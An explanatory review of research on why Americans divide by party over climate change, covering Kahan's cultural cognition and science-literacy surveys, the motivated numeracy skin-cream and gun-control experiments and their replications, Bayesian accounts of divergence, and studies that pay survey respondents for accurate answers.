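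These speakers are believable because speaking out is risky for them, but that risk also makes them scarce. Inglis had lost his seat in 2010, and none of the four speakers in the 2019 advertisements held office. Benegal and Scruggs named Carlos Curbelo, a Florida congressman, as a Republican who might be especially persuasive on climate. He lost his seat to a Democrat six months later. Dissenters' warnings become less surprising once they leave office or other Republicans stop regarding them as members of the party.

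A statement is arguably stronger evidence about the climate when the speaker risks more by making it. If many Republican leaders changed their position together, each would risk less, so each statement would be weaker evidence, but Republican voters would have a much clearer party cue to follow. Tesler's experiment suggests that a clearer cue could reduce scepticism, but researchers have had no such change to study since the 1990s.

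## Surveys of worldview and science literacy

Several American surveys have found that people who understand more science disagree more with one another about climate change. If people followed party leaders because they couldn't judge the science, those who understood more should depend less on leaders and disagree less. The best-known result comes from Kahan and colleagues, though the effect was small and has more than one possible explanation.

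### What Kahan and colleagues measured

In a January 2010 online survey, 1,540 American adults rated how much risk climate change poses "to human health, safety, or prosperity" from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extreme risk). The average rating was 5.7.

The survey tested science literacy with eight questions on basic physics and biology, none of them about the climate. For example, 68 percent of respondents knew that antibiotics don't kill viruses, and 45 percent knew that the Earth takes a year to go round the Sun.

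Another 14 problems tested numeracy. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10, and only 12 percent of respondents got this right. The hardest problem was about a breast cancer test given to 100 women, 10 of whom have a tumour. The test detects nine of the tumours but also gives a positive result for nine healthy women. Nine of the 18 women who test positive therefore have cancer, so a woman with a positive result has a 50 percent chance of having it. Only 3 percent of respondents worked this out. Kahan and colleagues combined the two tests into one score for science comprehension.

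The researchers then compared hierarchical individualists, who scored in the top half of the sample on both the hierarchy and individualism scales, with egalitarian communitarians, who scored in the bottom half on both.

Concern about climate change was slightly lower among people with higher science literacy (a correlation of −0.05) and numeracy (−0.09). If the knowledge-deficit view were right, concern would have been higher among them.

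If the knowledge-deficit view were right, the gap between worldviews should also have been narrower among people with high comprehension. Its defenders accept that people copy their group's opinions, but see this as a shortcut for those who can't assess the evidence.

Hierarchical individualists rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 on average and egalitarian communitarians at 7.4, a gap of 4.25 points. Concern rose slightly with science comprehension among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell slightly among hierarchical individualists (−0.12), so the gap was wider among people with high comprehension scores. Hierarchical individualists scored slightly higher on average than egalitarian communitarians in both numeracy (8.0 compared with 7.5) and science literacy (6.3 compared with 6.0).

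### How much the gap widened

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other can account for, so comprehension accounted for about 0.6 percent of the variation in concern among egalitarian communitarians and 1.4 percent among hierarchical individualists. Test scores were little help in predicting how worried someone was compared with others in their group, though group membership itself was a strong predictor of concern.

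What Kahan and colleagues found is called an interaction effect, which means that the effect of one thing depends on another. Rain helps a farmer whose fields are dry and harms one whose fields are flooded, so the average effect of rain on farmers may be close to zero even though it matters to both. The size of the interaction in the climate survey can be worked out from the formula that Kahan and colleagues fitted to the answers:

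$$R = -0.04\,S - 0.46\,H - 0.30\,I - 0.05\,HS - 0.02\,IS$$

Here $R$ is the risk rating, $S$ is science comprehension, $H$ is hierarchy and $I$ is individualism, all measured in standard deviations from the average. The formula reduces to $-0.76 - 0.11S$ for a clear hierarchical individualist ($H = I = 1$) and to $0.76 + 0.03S$ for a clear egalitarian communitarian ($H = I = -1$).

One standard deviation of the risk rating is 3.4 points. Moving from low comprehension ($S = -1$) to high comprehension ($S = 1$) therefore lowers the hierarchical individualist's rating by about 0.7 points and raises the egalitarian communitarian's by about 0.2. The gap between them grows from 4.7 points to 5.6, so most of the disagreement is already present among people who did badly on the tests.

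The widening is also barely statistically significant. If comprehension made no difference to the gap, chance would produce a result at least this strong between four and five times in 100. Letting the gap vary with comprehension raised the share of variation the model explained from 30 to 31 percent. The survey is stronger evidence against the knowledge-deficit view, which predicted that the gap would shrink, than for the claim that knowledge widens it.

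The same people also rated the risk of nuclear power, and the same calculation gives a gap between the groups that grows from 1.5 points at low comprehension to 2.6 at high comprehension. This time, concern fell in both groups as comprehension rose, by about 2.2 points among hierarchical individualists and 1.1 among egalitarian communitarians. The most skilled egalitarian communitarians were less afraid than the others in their group, whereas they should have been the most afraid if they were using their skills to defend the group's fear of nuclear power. Kahan and colleagues count the nuclear result in favour of their theory because the gap widened, but at least part of the explanation seems to be that knowledge reassured both groups, and hierarchical individualists more.

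### Why a harmful belief can make sense for one person

Kahan and colleagues attribute the wider gap to the social penalty for disagreeing with one's peers. They call the result a "tragedy of the risk-perception commons", after Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay about a shared pasture. Each herder gains by adding another animal, but if they all do, they ruin the grass. In the same way, a mistaken belief about the climate can help a person keep friends, but if millions of people form their beliefs this way, the country may fail to deal with a real danger.

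The survey did not measure what respondents stood to lose by disagreeing with their friends, or whether the more skilled respondents were better at explaining away unwelcome evidence. Kahan and colleagues called the explanation provisional and asked for experiments to test it.

### Education and self-rated understanding

Other surveys had already found wider partisan gaps among people who were more educated or thought they understood the subject well. *Education, politics and opinions about climate change* (Hamilton, 2011) analysed two telephone surveys from 2008, one of 541 people in New Hampshire and one of 1,008 in rural Michigan. Respondents to both said whether they expected global warming to seriously threaten their way of life in their lifetime. Among people in New Hampshire who said they understood the issue very well, 64 percent of Democrats and 14 percent of Republicans expected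 such a threat.

In New Hampshire, each step up in self-rated understanding roughly doubled the odds that a strong Democrat would see a threat, and cut them by about a third for a strong Republican. These opposite effects nearly cancelled out, so understanding appeared to make no difference in the whole sample. The effect of understanding clearly depended on party only in New Hampshire, and the effect of education clearly did so only in Michigan, although all the estimates pointed in the same direction.

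McCright and Dunlap had far more data, from ten annual Gallup polls between 2001 and 2010. The table gives the percentage of respondents who thought the effects of global warming had already begun.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No college degree | 59 | 40 | 19 |
| College degree | 79 | 45 | 34 |
| Say they understand the issue less than very well | 62 | 44 | 18 |
| Say they understand it very well | 79 | 37 | 42 |

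Republicans with a degree were slightly more likely than those without one to accept that warming had begun. The difference between graduates and non-graduates was much larger among Democrats, and only for that reason was the gap between the parties wider among graduates. Education can therefore be associated with more accurate beliefs in both parties and also with more disagreement between them. *Understanding factual belief polarization* makes a similar point about government officials, whose beliefs are more accurate than those of ordinary citizens but, on some issues, match their party's position more closely.

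Republicans who said they understood global warming very well, by contrast, were less likely than other Republicans to think it had begun. But these respondents were rating their own understanding, and a person can feel well informed without knowing the basics of climate science. Hamilton gives the example of someone who hears that a scientist has found rising temperatures on Mars and takes this as evidence that the sun is warming the Earth.

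Studies that test people's actual knowledge have had mixed results. Hamilton notes that his earlier analysis of the 2006 General Social Survey found that people who scored better on a science quiz were simply more concerned about climate change. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, used the 2006 and 2010 rounds of the same survey to examine six issues. On climate, the gap between liberals and conservatives was wider among people who had taken more science courses or scored higher on a science test, but not clearly wider among people with more education in general.

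Their climate analysis uses data from only 141 people, because the survey included the climate question only in 2010 and not every respondent received every question. The interaction with science literacy accounted for nearly 10 percent of the variation that the other measures left unexplained, far more than in Kahan and colleagues' survey of 1,540 people. Small samples can reliably detect only large effects, so statistically significant estimates from them tend to be too large.

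Brown and Hamilton (2021) note that researchers have replicated the interaction between education and politics for a number of environmental opinions, so the general pattern doesn't depend on this one small sample. Scientific American's *Why Smart People Are Vulnerable to Putting Tribe Before Truth*, a popular account by Kahan, reports the same pattern among people who are more willing to change their minds when they learn something new. This is surprising, because such people ought to be the least likely to defend their group's position whatever the evidence.

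### Risks that don't divide people

Science comprehension doesn't split the public on most subjects. In *On the Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge and Extraordinary Science Ignorance*, Kahan uses a 2014 survey of 1,800 Americans to compare many kinds of risk. Respondents further to the right saw less risk in global warming (a correlation of −0.65), private gun ownership (−0.55) and fracking for gas (−0.50). But politics was almost unrelated to how people rated the risks of artificial sweeteners, genetically modified food or the magnetic fields around power lines.

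Drummond and Fischhoff likewise found no political divide over genetically modified food or nanotechnology, even among the more educated. People did divide by politics and religion on stem cell research, the Big Bang and human evolution, and these gaps were generally wider among those with more education.

This is hard to reconcile with the original cultural theory of risk, which predicts that people who blame industry for inequality will be suspicious of genetically modified food, because large companies develop and sell it, and that people who value commerce will defend it. In *What is the “science of science communication”?*, Kahan (2015) argues that worldviews divide people over a risk only after positions on it have become signs of loyalty to opposing groups. That fits the surveys but doesn't explain how the positions come to signal loyalty. Party leaders are an obvious possible cause.

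Kahan also uses genetically modified food to argue that misinformation is not enough to divide the public. Supporters of labelling spent $25 million on ballot measures in Oregon, Washington and California and lost all three. Fewer than half of Americans realised that such food was already on sale. However, the campaigners had not won over either main party. The comparison is therefore evidence against the idea that campaigns of doubt divide voters directly, but such campaigns may still divide them through politicians.

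### Climate knowledge and curiosity

Knowledge about the climate may not be linked to political polarization in the same way as general science literacy. Drummond and Fischhoff analyzed answers to five questions about the polar regions and found that the gap between liberals and conservatives was no wider among people who got more of them right. With 141 respondents, though, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

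Climate knowledge is also hard to test without testing politics. In 2011 and 2012 Hamilton used surveys to learn which climate facts people believed. According to the University of New Hampshire (2012), he warned that people may discount "even well-established observations" in favour of claims that suit their ideology. A Republican who gives the wrong answer about Arctic sea ice may not know the right one, or may have heard it and rejected it. Kahan later wrote a climate quiz designed to avoid this problem.

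Science curiosity is the clearest exception to the usual pattern. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Science curiosity research program* defines it as the motivation to seek out and consume scientific information. According to a summary by the project, people with more of it were more likely to accept human-caused climate change whatever their politics, and curiosity counteracts the tendency for political gaps to be wider among people with greater science comprehension.

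Curiosity could raise acceptance of the scientists' view without narrowing the gap between liberals and conservatives. If it raises acceptance by ten points in both groups, both move closer to the scientists but remain as far apart as before. The gap narrows only if curiosity raises acceptance more among conservatives than among liberals.

Kahan, Landrum and colleagues also tested how scientific curiosity affects what people choose to read. Participants could pick a story that supported their side's position on climate change or one with surprising evidence against it. People with low or moderate curiosity tended to choose the supportive story, and highly curious people the surprising one. According to PBS's *Scientific curiosity could bridge partisan divide, new study says*, liberal Democrats with moderate curiosity had a 44 percent chance of choosing a surprising story, such as one with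 a headline about ice increasing in the Antarctic.

The experiment did not show whether people changed their minds after reading. It also does not show that making people more curious would make them accept climate science, because curious people may differ from others in other ways. For example, people who enjoy science probably trust scientists more. Drummond and Fischhoff found that people with more confidence in the scientific community were more likely to accept its findings on all six issues. On the five issues where they could test it, the effect of trust did not depend on people's politics or religion, which is similar to what Kahan found for curiosity.

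### Whether worldview is more than politics

Critics object that the worldview scales restate political opinions. The six hierarchy items include "Our society would be better off if the distribution of wealth was more equal" and "Discrimination against minorities is still a very serious problem in our society." A pollster could use either to tell Democrats from Republicans. A further problem is that the individualism items about government are close in subject to climate policy.

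Kahan and colleagues reply that worldview predicts climate concern better than politics does. Republican identification correlated at 0.48 with the hierarchy scale and 0.23 with the individualism scale, so the scales only partly overlap with party. Party and ideology together explained 24 percent of the variation in concern, the two worldview scales explained 31 percent, and all four measures together explained 35 percent.

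The typical hierarchical individualist was only a slightly conservative independent who leaned Republican, and the typical egalitarian communitarian was a similarly mild Democrat. Based on their politics alone, the two should have been about 2.2 points apart on the risk scale, but the actual gap was nearly twice that.

This comparison favours the worldview scales, because they combine answers to 12 questions while the survey measured party and ideology with one question each. Averaging over many questions reduces the effect of any that people misread or answer carelessly. Twelve questions about politics might have predicted climate concern as well as the worldview scales did. A fair test would use measures of equal length and leave out the worldview questions about government.

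The objection is less serious for the finding about comprehension, because Kahan and colleagues found the same pattern when they used party and ideology instead of worldview. On a measure that combined climate and nuclear risk, the gap between conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats widened somewhat more with comprehension than the gap between worldviews did. When they put all four measures into one formula, the interactions with comprehension were significant together, but none was significant on its own. So the survey can't show whether the best-informed people are defending a way of life or following a party.

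### Other reasons the best informed might disagree most

McCright and Dunlap attribute their results to elite cues, since Democrats and Republicans hear opposite messages about the climate from their leaders and educated people pay more attention to those messages. Tesler found that conservatives who followed politics closely became especially sceptical about global warming only after the 1990s. Exposure to party messages fits this timing better than reasoning skill alone, because attentive conservatives were presumably just as good at reasoning earlier, when their leaders' messages were different.

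Drummond and Fischhoff suggest that educated people may be more likely to know which side their group has taken, and therefore what they ought to think or say. They also suggest that knowledge may increase people's confidence faster than their understanding, leading them to take more extreme positions. This could explain why people who only think they know a lot are also polarized, which skill at reasoning can't easily explain.

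Careless answers might explain some of the widening. Respondents who guess at the maths problems may also choose a number on the risk scale without much thought, and random answers pull the two groups' averages together. The gap would then look smaller among low scorers even if their real opinions were as divided as those of high scorers.

Different prior beliefs could also widen the gap without any bias, if well-informed conservatives have found more reasons to distrust climate scientists and well-informed liberals have found more reasons to trust them. To distinguish this from motivated reasoning, researchers need to control the evidence people see and check whether the more skilled reasoners judge it differently when it favours the other side.

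## Experiments on whether skilled reasoners are more biased

If skilled reasoners use their abilities to defend their side, their judgement of evidence should depend more on which side it favours than other people's does. A well-known experiment on gun control found that pattern. Several later experiments, including one with an unusually representative sample, found that people read data more accurately when it suited their side, but did not find that skill made this bias worse.

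### Who counts as an expert

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus*, asked 1,500 American adults to imagine that a friend wanted to know whether a book's author was a trustworthy expert. The author was an invented scientist with a doctorate from one elite university, a post at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Everyone saw the same credentials, but the researchers randomly varied whether an excerpt from the book described global warming as an established danger or an uncertain one.

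When the author warned of danger, 88 percent of egalitarian communitarians but only 23 percent of hierarchical individualists accepted the author as an expert. When an author with the same credentials played down the danger, hierarchical individualists were the more likely group to do so. People who judge experts this way can sincerely believe that most experts agree with them, so two groups could both respect science and still disagree about what scientists think.

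If each group dismisses scientists who contradict it, telling the public about the scientific consensus should push the groups further apart. *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?* (2017), a reply to Kahan from Sander van der Linden and other critics, argues that this prediction has largely failed. Van der Linden's own research favours telling people about the consensus, so he has a stake in the answer. But in his experiment on misinformation, people on average raised their estimates of the consensus after reading about it.

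The 2011 study tested whether people are biased, but not whether skilled reasoners are more biased than others. It also could not mark any answer wrong, because a participant might have good reasons to doubt even a scientist with an impressive career.

### The skin-cream problem

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave people a problem with a right answer. In spring 2013, 1,111 American adults took a numeracy test and also read a description of one invented study. Their average score on the test was 3.7 correct answers. In the neutral version of the study, medical researchers tested a new cream for skin rashes by counting how many patients had got better or worse after two weeks, both among those who used it and among those who didn't.

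| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who didn't use it.

The right way to tell whether the cream works is to compare rates of improvement. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* that 223 of 298 treated patients improved (74.8 percent), compared with 107 of 128 untreated patients (83.6 percent), so the patients who used the cream did worse. It is easy to conclude the opposite from the raw counts. Among treated patients, 223 improved and only 75 got worse, but most untreated patients also improved. More patients improved with the cream than without it, 223 compared with 107, but the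 treated group was more than twice as large.

Some participants saw the same table with the column headings swapped, so the correct answer was that the cream helped. Both shortcuts still led to the wrong answer.

The remaining participants saw the same four numbers in a study of gun control. The rows were cities that had banned private citizens from carrying concealed handguns in public and cities that had not, and the columns showed how many had seen crime fall or rise in the next year. The researchers again swapped the headings for some participants, so that the table, read correctly, supported the ban in one version and counted against it in the other.

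Across all versions, only 41 percent of participants chose the right answer, fewer than the 50 percent expected from guessing. In the skin-cream versions, people with higher numeracy did better and politics made no difference. About 75 percent of the top tenth in numeracy got those versions right, but only 57 percent of the top tenth got the gun-control versions right.

Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who had answered three numeracy questions correctly with people who had answered seven. Among the low scorers, partisans were 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly if the gun data supported their side than if the data contradicted it. Among the high scorers, the difference was 45 points. The next table shows how many percentage points more likely a high scorer was than a low scorer to be right, with margins of error in brackets.

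| | Data supported their side | Data supported the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |

The quick answer was always wrong. The researchers argue that when it suited a participant's side, even a numerate person had no reason to check it and accepted it. When it was unwelcome, everyone had a reason to look harder, but only numerate people could find the mistake. They also argue that participants weren't picking their party's answer without looking at the table, because less numerate partisans could have done that just as well.

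The statistical evidence for the effect of skill is weaker than the two figures suggest. The increase from 25 to 45 points has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true increase could be as small as 4. Also, only roughly a tenth of participants scored seven or higher. If they were spread evenly, only about 55 of them saw a gun-control version, or about 14 for each combination of party and result. The estimate for high scorers therefore depends heavily on the model's assumptions about how accuracy changes with numeracy.

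Unexpectedly, a participant with average politics and average numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to be right when the data showed that crime rose under the gun ban than when they showed that it fell. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people across the political spectrum expected such a ban not to work. If so, expectations influenced how people read the table even when their party identity gave them little reason to prefer one answer.

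### Attempts to repeat the result

An early challenge was Ballarini and Sloman's *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (2017). Participants were biased towards their own side, but the more numerate were no more biased than the rest. When the researchers had participants consider competing interpretations of the data before answering, the numerate were more likely than others to choose a correct interpretation that contradicted their beliefs.

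Kahan objected that this was not a fair test. In an email reproduced in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on a statistics blog, he told the two researchers that their sample differed from his in size and in how widely its members varied in numeracy and ideology. Their replication had only 55 participants, far too few to detect a 20-point change in a gap. If nearly everyone in a sample is numerate, or nearly everyone is liberal, there are too few others to compare them with.

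Kahan and Peters also replied in a paper that rumours of the "nonreplication" were greatly exaggerated, and reported replicating the original result with 1,596 people. Connor and colleagues count this as a successful replication, along with three studies by other teams. One of those, by Nurse and Grant, tested 504 Australians on the topic of climate change.

A guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project pointed out that researchers need to know what an effect is before they can judge whether a study has replicated it. Researchers have used "motivated numeracy" to mean both the finding that people interpret political data more accurately when the data support their views and the finding that this tendency is stronger in more numerate people. Only the second finding would show that skill deepens division.

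The study by Connor and colleagues illustrates the confusion. They recruited 746 people, mostly British, and measured their worldview instead of their party. The data participants read concerned a strict immigration policy meant to reduce radicalization, rather than gun control. Participants' worldviews affected how well they read the data, which the researchers describe as reproducing motivated numeracy. But they found no sign that the effect was larger among more numerate people.

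That null result is not very informative. The researchers had planned for 1,600 participants but could afford fewer than half of them. Their numeracy test was also easy, with an average score of 5.37 out of 7, and it did little to identify people who could solve the problem. Participants who scored above average read the table correctly 46 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the rest. With so small a difference overall, the study could hardly show that numeracy helps only when the answer is welcome. Participants also spent ten minutes researching their topic online beforehand, which those in the original study did not do.

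Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, ran a larger test and set their analysis plan in advance. They had about 3,000 participants and found no general tendency for numeracy to increase partisan bias, according to *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* (2024). The 2024 study also tested for the effect and did not find it consistently.

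*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) best answers the objection about samples. In January 2022 the researchers tested 2,355 members of AmeriSpeak, a panel that recruits from a random sample of American households instead of accepting volunteers. They had confirmed with one of the original researchers that the panel was representative enough to meet the earlier criticism. Each participant saw the original four numbers with labels about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes.

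Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their political side. The same increase in numeracy score raised the chance of a correct answer by 11.1 points when that answer suited their side and by 11.0 points when it went against their side. According to the original theory, numeracy should have made almost no difference when the answer went against their side.

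The results for gun control alone pointed in the opposite direction from the original study's. People in the lower half of the sample for numeracy were 19 points more accurate when the correct answer suited their side. In the upper half the difference was only 2 points, which could easily be chance. With about 470 people per topic, the results for any one topic are uncertain, and the difference between the two halves may be partly noise. Only the tax question showed a pattern like the original, and it was not statistically significant.

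Stagnaro and colleagues summarize earlier work more harshly than Connor and colleagues do. They count one independent success, the Australian study, against several failures, and class the results of Persson and colleagues as mixed. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024), a philosophical critique, calls the science "hardly settled". That is fair to the studies as a whole, but the 2023 experiment deserves more weight because it had twice as many participants as the original, covered five issues and used the kind of sample that Kahan and Peters had asked for.

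Even the simpler bias does not appear on every political topic. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 people similar tables about subjects the parties had argued over bitterly, such as masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to read the tables correctly.

*Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024) applied the idea to climate change by asking people to judge two invented studies with different outcomes. People's judgements leaned towards their existing attitudes, and numerate people were better at telling the two outcomes apart. Numeracy did not clearly change how far people leaned, but the researchers say the data on this were inconclusive.

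### How people can diverge without a motive

Two people can also draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence without wanting to protect a party. Suppose Ann and Ben both think there is a 50 percent chance that warming will seriously damage their region. A government agency then publishes an alarming report.

Ann trusts the agency. She thinks it would publish such a report 80 percent of the time if the danger were real and 20 percent of the time if it were not. The report is therefore four times as likely if the danger is real, a likelihood ratio of 4. Ben thinks the agency writes soberly when it has solid evidence and sounds the alarm when it has little, because it needs the attention. He puts the two chances at 40 and 80 percent, a likelihood ratio of 1/2.

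A 50 percent chance is the same as odds of 1 to 1. As in the example of a politician's warning, each of them should multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio:

$$\text{Ann: } \frac{1}{1} \times 4 = \frac{4}{1}, \text{ or } 80\% \qquad\qquad \text{Ben: } \frac{1}{1} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{2}, \text{ or } 33\%$$

They began in agreement and are now 47 points apart. If a second report arrives and they treat it as separate evidence of the same kind, Ann goes to 94 percent and Ben to 20. This requires Ben to have a rather low opinion of the agency. If he merely thought its reports were worthless, his likelihood ratio would be 1 and he would stay at 50 percent, still 30 points from Ann after the first report.

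Skill can widen such a gap. Suppose two less careful readers, one with Ann's opinion of the agency and one with Ben's, take in only part of what the report implies, so their likelihood ratios are 2 and 3/4. They end up at 67 and 43 percent, only 24 points apart. Ann and Ben disagree more because they work out more of what the report implies under their different assumptions.

The expert-judgement study could have a similar explanation. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that global warming is dangerous and thinks there is an even chance that a given author is a real expert. This person assumes that real experts are right 90 percent of the time and other authors half the time. If the author warns of danger, the person should raise the chance that the author is an expert to 62 percent. If the author denies the danger, the person should lower it to 26 percent. Someone who is 90 percent sure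 that there is no danger should make the opposite judgements. Each would be using a belief about the climate to assess the author, much as people would doubt a geographer who placed Paris in Spain.

Reasoning of this kind can be sound and still lead to a false belief. In a working-paper version of *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook give the example of a four-year-old whose parents and grandparents all say that Santa Claus is real. It isn't irrational for the child to disbelieve another child who says Santa isn't real.

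On Kahan's definition, Ben's reasoning would be politically motivated if he chose the likelihood ratio according to which conclusion suits his side. One test is to give him a reassuring report from the same agency. If he believes that the agency publishes alarming reports 40 percent of the time when there is danger and 80 percent when there is none, he should expect reassuring reports 60 percent of the time when there is danger and 20 percent when there is none. A reassuring report should therefore raise his estimate of the danger from 50 to 75 percent. If he treats both the alarming report and the reassuring one as reasons not to worry, no consistent opinion of the agency can explain his answers.

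### Giving people less time to think

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, measured both party and prior belief to separate their effects on judgements about the climate. They also controlled how much people could think, which addressed a weakness in all the numeracy studies. Numerate people differ from others in many ways, including what they already know, so comparing the two groups cannot isolate the effect of reasoning itself.

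In two online experiments, American participants rated how much they agreed with six arguments, three supporting the mainstream view of climate change and three opposing it. One supporting argument was based on evidence that temperatures were rising faster than at any time in the past 1,700 years. The corresponding opposing argument was that twentieth-century warming was within the natural range of the past 3,000 years. None of the arguments mentioned parties or policies.

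A randomly chosen group had to memorize a pattern of dots before each argument, keep it in mind while reading, and answer within 28 seconds. The others could take as long as they liked. If people use reasoning to defend their party, Republicans with time to think should agree more with the sceptical arguments and less with the mainstream ones than Republicans under pressure, and Democrats should do the reverse. These differences should remain among people who started with the same beliefs about the climate.

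Once the researchers took prior beliefs into account, extra thinking brought people's ratings of the arguments more closely into line with what they already believed about climate change, but did not increase the effect of party. This happened both among people who accepted human-caused warming and among people who rejected it, so thinking did not simply move everyone towards the scientific consensus.

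A pilot study for the experiments, run without time pressure, found a similar result. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more divided by party in how they rated the arguments, much as in the survey of worldview and science literacy. This link disappeared when the researchers accounted for prior beliefs. More reflective people relied more on their beliefs about the climate, which differed between the parties.

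Party and prior belief were only moderately correlated, at 0.34 in one experiment and 0.44 in the other. Bago and colleagues found that most participants in both parties accepted human-caused warming. Researchers can therefore compare, for example, Republicans who accept it with Republicans who don't.

But counting prior beliefs separately can hide the influence of party. A Republican may have become sceptical fifteen years ago because Republican leaders were, and may now judge each new argument by that belief. The analysis would attribute this to prior belief, although party loyalty produced the belief. In one of the two experiments, participants stated their beliefs about the climate only after rating the arguments, and the rating might have affected their answers. The other experiment avoided this by asking beforehand.

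Another weakness is that the time limit was the average time people had needed just to read the material in an earlier test, so many participants probably had to skim. The example about the past 1,700 years is more than 150 words long and full of dates and figures. The experiment may therefore have limited how much of each argument people read as well as how long they thought about it.

### Reasoning skill and the climate divide

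There is fairly good evidence that people read political data better when it suits them. In their experiment, Stagnaro and colleagues still found an advantage of 8.1 points after accounting for participants' prior beliefs about the issue, so those beliefs do not seem to explain all of it. Some of the remaining difference may come from people who understood the table but answered according to what they thought was true in general.

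The claim that skill increases this bias now has much weaker support. It rests mainly on the original experiment, a replication by the same researchers and a few other studies. The most representative test found no such effect, and numerate people in it were more accurate even when the answer was unwelcome. It would therefore be a mistake to tell teachers that better mathematics lessons will make their pupils more partisan.

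Surveys still show that people who know more science are somewhat more divided over climate change. These surveys measured opinions people had formed over years, while the replications measured how people read one small table. Skilled reasoners may be more divided because they apply different starting beliefs more consistently, or because they hear more from party leaders. Both explanations could apply to someone who takes a belief from a trusted politician and then reasons carefully from it.

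## Tests of whether partisans mean what they tell climate pollsters

A Republican who tells a pollster that humans are not warming the planet may privately think that they are. If many people answer this way, polls exaggerate how divided Americans are over the climate. Researchers have tested for this by paying people to be accurate and by asking about pictures that nobody could honestly misread. Payments usually narrow the gap between the parties' answers, but on heavily disputed facts most of it remains.

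### What a survey answer can reflect

A partisan's answer to a climate poll may be sincere, or it may be expressive responding, which means showing loyalty to a side by giving an answer one does not believe. Suppose half of Republicans accept that humans are causing warming, but a fifth of those deny it to pollsters. The poll then shows 40 percent acceptance. If 80 percent of Democrats accept it and all of them say so, the measured gap between the parties is 40 points and the true gap is 30. Democrats can answer expressively too, for example by claiming to be more worried than they are.

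Some people don't know the answer and guess, leaning towards their party's view. Suppose 40 percent of each party know that a statement about the climate is true, and everyone else guesses. If 70 percent of the guessing Democrats and 30 percent of the guessing Republicans choose "true", then 82 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans will get it right. The parties differ by 24 points even though their members know the same amount and nobody has lied. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (Bullock and Lenz, 2019) points out that researchers have only begun to separate beliefs that people already hold from answers they make up on the spot.

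People may also answer a different question from the one the pollster meant. A diner who hated the food may give the waiter a bad rating because the form asks only about the service. Similarly, a Republican asked what causes warming may answer as if the question were about fuel taxes.

Partisans who hide a belief from pollsters can still act on it in private, but those who guess at an answer have no hidden belief to act on.

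### Paying for correct answers

People who privately know the right answer should be more willing to give it if it earns them money. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) tested this with questions about the economy. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, also asked about other subjects, including how much temperatures had risen. Both teams offered an incentive to a random subset of participants.

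The table gives their main results, as reported in *Expressive Survey Responding*, a review of the field by Malka and Adelman (2022). Prior and colleagues measure bias as the percentage of questions on which people made errors that favored their own party, minus the percentage on which their errors favored the other party. Bullock and colleagues measure it as the average distance between Democrats' and Republicans' answers, expressed as a percentage of the answer scale.

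| Experiment | Incentive | Bias without it | Bias with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior and colleagues, first | Money for correct answers | 12.9 | 8.1 |
| Prior and colleagues, second | Money for correct answers | 9.9 | 3.8 |
| Prior and colleagues, second | A request to be accurate | 9.9 | 3.4 |
| Bullock and colleagues, first | A prize draw for correct answers | 11.8 | 5.3 |
| Bullock and colleagues, second | Money for correct answers | 14.5 | 5.8 |
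| Bullock and colleagues, second | Money for correct answers or "don't know" | 14.5 | 2.8 |

The incentives reduced bias less reliably than these figures suggest. The drop in the first row could easily be due to chance. The figures for the second experiment by Prior and colleagues cover only people who saw no reminder that the questions concerned the economy under President George W. Bush, a Republican. Among people who saw the reminder, neither the money nor the request reduced the bias. A similar request had no clear effect in the first experiment by Bullock and colleagues.

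It is also unclear what the money changed. When Bullock and colleagues paid people for answering "don't know", they chose it nearly half the time, and the researchers counted it as a neutral answer. In a further analysis, the researchers found that paying for correct answers did not make people more accurate, as it should have done if partisans had secretly known the truth. The result makes more sense if many of them were guessing and the money led them to guess less in their party's favour.

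These experiments provide little evidence about how sincerely partisans answer climate questions. The results are averages over many questions and may not hold for the one about temperature. That question also asked for an exact figure, the rise between 1950–1980 and 2010, whereas politicians argue about whether humans are responsible for warming and what to do about it. The gaps between the parties were also small before anyone offered money.

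Peterson and Iyengar ran a harder test in 2021, with five questions on which the parties strongly disagree, including one about the scientific consensus on human-caused warming. Most of the gaps were between 30 and 50 percentage points, and payment reduced them by about a third on average. A second study, mostly about COVID-19, also asked about climate change, voter fraud and crime by immigrants. The gaps on these other subjects averaged 32 points. Offering 25 cents for each correct answer reduced them by 9 points, and offering a dollar reduced them by 6. Neither offer reduced the gaps on COVID-19. Malka and Adelman give no separate figure for climate from either study.

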